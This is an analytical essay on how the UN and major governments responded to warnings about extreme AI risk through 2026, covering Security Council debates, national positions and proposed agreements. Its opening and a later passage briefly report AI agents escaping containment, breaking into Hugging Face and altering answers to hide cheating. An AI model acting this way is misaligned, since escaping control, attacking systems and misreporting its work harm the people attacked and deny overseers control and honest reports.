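In 2025 Bengio had described a gap in scientific knowledge. A year later he reported that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating, actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, and said they could do so.

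Bengio told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". He asked for licences for frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. He was introduced as co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, but he went further than the Panel had. Governments bar the Panel from prescribing policy, and it had declined, in a brief two days earlier, to predict severe loss of control.

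Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them with their developers' intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. He did not want laboratories in San Francisco to make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). His own company's agents had escaped from a test two months earlier, so who judges a developer's evidence was already a practical question. He proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings.

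Amodei said that AI, badly managed, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He named two dangers, misuse and loss of control, and offered the most detailed plan for cooperation, in order of difficulty, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

1. Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
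2. Evaluation and verification, so that states can assess frontier systems and check each other's commitments.
3. Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

The first step would mostly restate existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited developing such weapons since 1975. But that treaty has no inspectors, so the second step would add something it lacks.

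Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, was the least inclined to talk about catastrophe. He warned against science-fiction imagery and said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI and mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, so his proposals suited its interests. Large developers can more easily afford to meet global testing standards than small ones can. Governments therefore had reason to treat all the proposals as coming from interested parties, though that doesn't make any of them wrong.

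All four agreed that the world needs better disclosure of AI incidents. The Council could have made disclosure compulsory for every state without settling whether AI might cause human extinction.

### The permanent members in September 2026

Britain and France accepted the warnings. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that company leaders were telling governments "in stark terms that it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put AI control at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards there, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The G20 is a forum of major economies outside the UN. No member has a formal veto, and Britain would set the agenda. Barrot wanted governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and establish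 a global mechanism for AI governance. He said the international community must now regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then".

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control did not justify pausing AI's development or building new global institutions to restrain it, according to ABC News. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and instead offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology. His position allows talks, voluntary company standards and bilateral agreements, but it rules out an international body with authority over American developers, including the weakest version of what Guterres once wanted.

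China's proposal was broader and vaguer. Fu asked for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", according to Xinhua. Endogenous risks arise within the technology itself, so the phrase could include loss of control, but it could equally mean ordinary software faults. He wanted humans always to make the final decision in military uses. He also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a global framework based on broad consensus in place soon.

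Fu spent much of the speech on access. He defended every country's right to choose its own AI products and attacked "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique". He also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had initiated in Shanghai and which he called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. China was recruiting members for its own organisation while recommending the UN as the main channel.

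Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks meant first of all ensuring human control over what AI does, which sounds close to Bengio's concern. But the deputy ambassador added that each state should decide on the controls for itself, and that any dialogue must be between governments and based on consensus. Independent oversight of the kind Guterres had requested the day before would meet none of these three conditions.

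### November 2026

By late November the Council had returned to the subject of weapons and war. *Security Council LIVE* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that Guterres told the open debate "killer robots must have no place in our future". According to Xinhua, he also asked governments to hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Safety regulators license all three before use, so the comparison implied more than the common baselines and independent oversight he requested.

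Fu said AI and unmanned systems could be tools for peace but could also be "drivers of conflict escalation", and asked all states to use and govern them responsibly (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). The meeting was about conflict resolution, so delegates had little reason to return to September's question of whether people can control the most capable civilian systems.

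### What a Council text would have required

The Council can express itself formally through resolutions and presidential statements. A reluctant permanent member can let a resolution through by abstaining. A presidential statement, which the president issues in the whole Council's name, generally isn't binding. It is still harder to pass over an objection than a resolution, because all fifteen members must agree and even an elected member with no veto can block it.

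The United States was the clearest obstacle to a Security Council resolution on AI. Under Trump, it would have vetoed a resolution requiring states to license developers, report incidents to an international body or admit inspectors. A mild text might have been possible under Biden, whose diplomats chaired the December 2024 meeting, but they had already chosen the General Assembly for their resolution on AI. Russia would have resisted anything that gave experts or officials authority over national decisions. China would probably have wanted language against technology blocs and trade barriers, which the United States would have refused.

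A narrow text on misuse looks more feasible, though even that would have been difficult. On 11 September 2026, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over references to particular groups and language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The subject was militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, where governments have similar interests. The United States and China preferred to deal directly with each other on AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had discussed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

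*Aware but Unwired* similarly finds that a new committee or a permanent agenda item on AI would need a consensus among the five permanent members that "does not currently exist", so it recommends regular briefings and better use of the experts the Council already has. It also argues that the debates themselves are useful, because governments that repeat a phrase such as "meaningful human control" across many meetings may gradually create customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

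That is possible for decisions to use force, where many governments already say they have such a duty. It is much less likely for frontier AI, where governments have described no common practice. Under the usual doctrine, a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is also not bound by it.

### Which of Guterres's words spread

The idea of "human control" spread most widely. In 2025 Portugal's president told the Council that "human control, decision and accountability" must be at the heart of the use of force, and China and Russia both used versions of the idea in 2026. But diplomats had been arguing about human control of weapons for years before Guterres warned of existential risk, so its popularity is weak evidence of his influence. Portugal also uses the term to mean a soldier's judgement, while Russia uses it to mean a government's authority over technology.

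The nuclear comparison, which Guterres had used in June 2023, also spread. In 2025 Greece's prime minister asked the Council to govern AI as it had once governed nuclear weapons, and Barrot made the comparison a year later. Neither the prime minister nor Barrot is on record in the Council as asking for the IAEA-style agency that Guterres had drawn from it.

The permanent members did not take up the word "existential". Guterres had attributed the warning to AI's creators in 2023, the American delegate used the word with contempt in 2025, and press accounts of September 2026 quote no minister from the five using it. By then, however, two of the five endorsed the substance of the warning. Miliband spoke of disaster "befalling the world" and Barrot of a runaway computer. Miliband gave the company leaders' testimony as his reason, which suggests that the incidents and the people responsible for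 them influenced him more than three years of speeches by the Secretary-General.

The Security Council has adopted no text on AI, so no Council text names loss of control or human extinction from it. The Council has not created anything Guterres requested, and no state has taken on an obligation through it. Among the permanent members, France and Britain supported doing more, as did some elected members. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, told the September meeting that governments must not let "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Neither France nor Britain is known to have put a draft to the vote, so the United States never had to use its veto.

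## Why governments endorsed less than Guterres asked for

The table sets Guterres's main requests beside the closest thing that governments had adopted by early December 2026.

| Request | Date | Closest adopted equivalent | Does it name the danger? | Vote | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Global Digital Compact | 2021 | The Compact, September 2024 | No; "new risks for humanity" from emerging technologies | None taken | Recommendation |
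| An emergency platform for global shocks | 2023 | Pact for the Future, Action 54: he may consider improvements within his existing powers | No; an AI disaster could fit the definition of a shock | None taken | Recommendation |
| An AI agency inspired by the IAEA | June 2023 | The Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | No | None taken | Sets up UN bodies but obliges no state |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | July 2023 | Two more years of talks on an instrument, November 2026 | No | None taken; the Assembly had backed the talks by 164 to 6 | A mandate to talk |
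| Human control of nuclear weapons | July 2023 | Assembly resolution, December 2025 | In part | 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions | Recommendation |
| A framework for AI in counter-terrorism | July 2023 | None | – | – | – |
| Common baselines for frontier AI | July 2026 | None | – | – | – |
| A framework for AI risks with independent oversight | September 2026 | None | – | – | – |

The last two rows are empty partly because the requests are new. Governments took nineteen months from the first consultations on the Compact to adopt it, so a framework that Guterres requested in September could hardly exist by December. The older rows are better evidence. They show that governments left the danger out of their texts and withheld the powers he wanted for a new body, two shortfalls that may have different causes.

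### What a Secretary-General gains by warning

A Secretary-General can give a warning on his own authority, while a resolution needs the agreement of governments that will be expected to follow it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people who draw attention to an issue by naming and dramatising it, then try to win over enough states that the others follow. The legal scholar Ian Johnstone applied the idea to the Secretary-General in a chapter of *Secretary or General?* (2007). On this view, asking for more than governments would accept was part of Guterres's job.

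The most useful precedent is from Kofi Annan, Secretary-General from 1997 to 2006. In September 1999 he challenged the General Assembly to find a way to stop mass killings inside a state without discarding national sovereignty, and many governments disliked the speech. Canada then sponsored a commission, which proposed a "responsibility to protect" populations in 2001. World leaders endorsed the principle by consensus in 2005, six years after the speech, and named the crimes it covers, including genocide. Guterres's warnings were three and a half years old at the end of 2026, so it may be too early to call them a failure.

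Guterres also lacked the kind of government sponsor that Annan had. One government adopted Annan's question as its own project, paid for the work and brought the answer into a negotiation. No government is known to have done this for the AI agency, not even Britain, which had welcomed the idea.

The Secretary-General's freedom to speak explains why there is a gap but not why its size varies so much. Guterres was as free to speak about nuclear command as about frontier AI, yet governments came much closer to his position on nuclear command. His opening speech at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026 is also hard to explain this way. If he was choosing his words to set the agenda, he had good reason to repeat the Scientific Panel's new warning about catastrophic harm, but he left it out. Defenders of this explanation can answer that persuasion depends on timing, and that he used stronger language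 in September, after company leaders had made ministers readier to listen. That may be right, but the explanation then fits whether he repeats a warning or omits it, so it doesn't rule out much.

### What consensus removes

At first glance, the voting record seems to strongly support the view that the need for consensus weakened the texts. Governments adopted the four texts of 2024 and resolution 79/325 without a vote, and none of the five mentions extinction from AI or loss of control over it. Firmer wording survived where sponsors accepted a vote. The nuclear resolution still "demanded" human control after nine states had opposed it, and the autonomous weapons resolution of 2025 survived separate votes on eleven paragraphs. In Geneva, where one objection is enough to block agreement, Russia got the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed from the mandate. CSIS describes the resolution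 that set up the Panel and the Dialogue as a "minimum common denominator".

The need for consensus does not easily explain the Compact's wording. The zero draft did not mention extinction or loss of control, so no delegation had to strike them out, and the warning about unknown risks to humanity was added during the negotiations. The Pact for the Future is even harder to explain this way. Governments adopted it by consensus even though it says that nuclear war could pose an existential threat to humanity, and any nuclear power could have objected. The five permanent members of the Security Council had already jointly declared in January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Governments evidently can accept the word "existential" by consensus when they already agree about the danger.

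People who blame consensus can reply that drafters leave out phrases they know will fail. This probably happens. The co-facilitators' first paper on the Panel included "early warnings", but the zero draft three weeks later did not. But nobody outside the room can tell whether drafters omitted a phrase because they feared it would fail or because they never thought of it.

Sponsors could also have put a resolution on loss of control to a vote and accepted that some states would oppose it, as Austria and its partners do on autonomous weapons. No government is known to have tried this by early December 2026. One reason may be that a divided vote weakens a resolution even when it passes. Russia's resolution on AI governance had just split the Second Committee, and a safety resolution passed over American and Chinese opposition would not bind either country and might not persuade them.

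### American policy from 2019 to 2026

The United States helped write non-binding rules on AI for about six years before it turned against the practice. During Donald Trump's first term, it endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20, both in 2019. It also helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. According to CSIS, the Biden administration then backed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and resolution 78/265 and a Council of Europe treaty on AI in 2024. The opposition of the past two years is therefore a change of position for both the United States and Trump.

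The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although the text was non-binding. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. An executive order the same month set out a plan to spread American standards globally by exporting American AI systems. CSIS reads this as a preference for setting rules through market dominance. The administration let resolution 79/325 pass that August, but Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council a month later, and in February 2026 the United States voted against the Panel's members.

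Trump presented the policy to the General Assembly himself on 22 September 2026, the day Guterres gave his farewell address there. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, which he falsely presents as a hoax. He acknowledged that "we have to be careful", but said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

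Trump objects more to other people controlling AI than to control itself. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Trump had dismissed the existential threat as a "hoax" on social media that month and had written that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ". In the same post, he reminded AI companies how much criminal and regulatory power his administration held over them. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. A government that can hold back a model at home would give up some of that power by sharing the decision with an international agency.

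### What China will accept

China argues for a central UN role in AI governance as strongly as the United States argues against one. Three days after the American plan of July 2025, it published its own, which made the UN the main forum for AI governance. That September its delegate told the UN that governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS. But China has been selective about which agreements it backs. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, wrote the General Assembly's resolution on capacity-building, and agreed with Biden that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It did not sign the ministerial statement on AI safety at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it did not join the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, who called for binding safety measures in September 2026. Those leaders warned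 that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it, the Jakarta Post reported.

Every text that China accepted leaves the inspection of Chinese laboratories to China. China prefers a process of broad consensus among governments, which would let it keep control of those inspections.

At talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi also proposed that the two countries coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even China, the UN's strongest defender among the leading AI powers, took its safety proposal directly to the US president.

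### Could the two powers have stopped it alone?

American and Chinese reluctance explains very well why governments did not grant the powers Guterres asked for, since an agency would have little to inspect without the two countries. CSIS makes the same point about the Global Dialogue, which it considers less relevant in the near term without the country that leads in AI.

The two powers' opposition is a much weaker explanation for the missing references to existential and catastrophic risk. Biden's government had signed a declaration on catastrophic harm from AI, and its ambassador called AI's challenges "existential" when she introduced resolution 78/265. But the resolution, which her government wrote, mentions neither. The Assembly can also act despite the two powers' opposition. It appointed the Panel's members over an American objection, and it adopted the nuclear resolution against the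 votes of the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

Other governments may hold back because they want the leading powers to take part. Finnemore and Sikkink argued that some states are "critical" to a norm because it cannot achieve its purpose without them, and gave landmine producers as an example. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons held back in this way in 2025, when they had the votes to open negotiations in New York but sent the subject back to Geneva. On frontier AI, only a handful of states are critical, and two of them matter far more than the others.

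### Access and representation

Most governments had no part in the international talks where the language of extreme AI risk took shape. In its final report of September 2024, Guterres's Advisory Body counted the members of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe treaty, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the texts of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries took part in all of them. The Advisory Body found that 118 took part in none, and most of those were in the global South. (These are not the 118 states that voted for the nuclear resolution; the figures match by chance.)

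The excluded countries reasonably used the first meeting with a seat for everyone to ask about computing power, training and a share in decisions. China's resolution on capacity-building attracted more co-sponsors than the American one, and in 2025 the Group of 77 held back its support for the Panel and the Dialogue until negotiators had strengthened the passages on capacity. According to CSIS, many of these governments also stressed the right of states to shape the Panel, while Western governments preferred to leave it to independent experts. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, raised the same concern when he closed the general debate in September 2026, warning against a world in which a few countries and companies control the technology, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026).

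The nuclear vote counts against the idea that developing countries care little about extreme danger. The Group of 77 has 134 members, and about sixty states are outside it. Five of those (Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States) voted against the resolution, so more than half of the 118 votes in favour must have come from this bloc of developing countries.

Countries can easily vote for limits on weapons they don't own, but rules on frontier AI might hurt these countries, because a ban on releasing the most capable open models would take away tools they could adapt for themselves. Licences and inspections for the largest training runs, however, would fall almost entirely on companies in the United States and China. These countries may worry more about precedent. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and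 denied them to the rest, and AI rules that kept the current leaders ahead would invite the same complaint.

Governments could endorse less than Guterres asked for without rejecting his warnings. Delegations have limited time and bargaining power, and most used theirs to seek access to AI. That doesn't explain why the governments that did worry about catastrophe, nearly all of them richer, didn't use the UN to say so.

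### Agreements outside the UN

Outside the UN, governments had already acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union published the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit where Guterres spoke the next day. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models, and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Less than five months later, many of the same governments sponsored a General Assembly resolution that reduced these concerns to the word "accidents".

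In September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced two other arrangements, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's new name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both names. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two commitments without the American name.

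Britain's plan is more ambitious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the country's G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for governments to agree:

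- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the technology serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's reason was that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". The three questions put to the UN texts give these results:

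| | Does it name the danger? | Does it create what Guterres asked for? | Support and legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes: catastrophic harm and issues of control, though not extinction | No; it promises cooperation on research and policy | 28 countries and the EU; a political declaration |
| US–China arrangement, 2026 | No; "risks and benefits" | In small part: the two countries could warn each other of incidents | Two governments; no treaty |
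| Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 | Yes, as Britain presents it | It could: it includes independent checks and incident reports | No state has adopted it |

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence that the setting affects the wording. The British government chose the guests, left out Russia and limited the subject to frontier AI, so nobody had to fit the warning into a text about development. Biden's officials endorsed the warning there, so disbelief does not explain why they left it out of the American resolution, which they wanted the whole Assembly to sponsor.

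Even in this series of summits, held outside the UN, the language about catastrophic risk did not last long. By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the title had changed from "safety" to "action", and the main statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign, partly because Britain thought the statement contained too little on national security.

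The U.S.-China dialogue has not produced any legal duty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Britain's plan has to get through the G20, which normally works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia. CSIS took Kratsios's 2025 speech as a sign that Washington distrusts voluntary compacts as well as UN rules.

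Defenders of these venues say that a few governments can move first and let others join. The Center on International Cooperation describes like-minded coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's universal bodies as efforts at different scales that might eventually come together at the UN. If that happens, the UN would mostly ratify what others had already worked out, but its role would still matter to the 118 countries that had no part in the earlier initiatives.

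### Doubts about the existential framing

Some governments and scholars think the warning is wrong, or harmful even if it might be right. Kratsios had dismissed the warning in 2025, and Trump told the Assembly that those who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". According to Roytburg, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, thought the fears of September 2026 were overblown.

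Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They fear that restricting powerful models to prevent a catastrophe would concentrate power and leave societies less able to recover from ordinary accidents. *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that talk of doomsday diverts attention from existing harms and suits companies that would rather avoid regulation.

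Guterres had given the same caution two weeks earlier, in the briefing where he first relayed the extinction warning. He never withdrew it, and he spent most of his time on present harms. A delegation that included discrimination and deepfakes in a resolution but left out extinction could fairly claim to be following his emphasis.

Worry about distraction was not the main reason, though, because governments also did not write strict rules on the harms they thought more urgent. The provisions on bias, privacy and deepfakes in the Assembly's texts are recommendations, hedged with phrases such as "where appropriate". Governments also missed Guterres's deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, even though armies are buying them and nobody calls them speculative. Doubt about the risks therefore can't explain why governments avoided obligations in these areas.

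Since 2025, the president of the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, has shared the sceptics' doubts, so those doubts may matter even if few others hold them. Elsewhere, the word "existential" had begun to spread, but with a different meaning. According to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, speakers at the Security Council's debate in September 2025 warned that the misuse or weaponisation of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. They accepted the size of the danger but attributed it to people with bad intentions, a problem for which governments already have criminal law, arms control and sanctions.

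### From five speakers to 128

All six explanations assume that Guterres mostly failed, but there is a case that he succeeded. According to Global Issues, Rahman said that 128 delegations raised AI in the general debate of September 2026, up from five four years earlier, and that more delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights. The 128 delegations were about two thirds of the 194 speakers. If a Secretary-General's real power is to decide what governments talk about, this looks like a large success, though one that resolutions would not show.

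The rise looks more impressive because the comparison starts four years earlier, in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nine months before Guterres first warned about extinction. Almost any account of the period would predict a steep rise from there. Global Issues' *General debate concludes, reaffirming primacy of the United Nations* (2023) already listed the misuse of AI among the main themes of the 2023 debate, although it used the phrase "existential threat" only for climate change. By then, Guterres had been giving his warning for three months, and millions of people had been using chatbots for ten months.

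Several events around the 2026 debate may also have contributed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and ministers then wrote their speeches during a row among the richest people in the industry. Trump was about to receive Xi for talks that included AI. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published during the debate, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. CeSIA and The Future Society had also helped to organise the call for "red lines" launched during the Assembly a year earlier.

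The number also measures mentions rather than agreement. Trump talked about AI at length, but to reject what Guterres wanted. Rahman said that control, accountability and fair access were prominent in the speeches. Guterres raised control and accountability in his address on the opening morning, but most leaders arrive with their texts already written, and developing countries were raising fair access before he did.

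The yearly counts between 2022 and 2026 would be better evidence. If they rose after his speeches, even in years with little AI news, that would support the claim that he influenced governments. A jump in 2026 alone would suggest that the incidents and the companies were the cause. He said very little about existential risk in 2025, so a high count that year would also suggest that governments had taken up the subject without him.

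Guterres's influence is easier to trace through the institutions he helped to start. He appointed the Advisory Body in October 2023, it proposed a scientific panel, and governments put the panel in the Compact. In September 2026, the day before the general debate opened, the panel's members published a definition of loss of control. Others were doing similar work. The Bletchley summit had commissioned an international report on AI safety under Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the UN's Panel, and it appeared in January 2025. Governments would have had a scientific assessment of the risks without Guterres, but not one from a panel that every member state could help to appoint, including the 118 that the earlier initiatives had left out.
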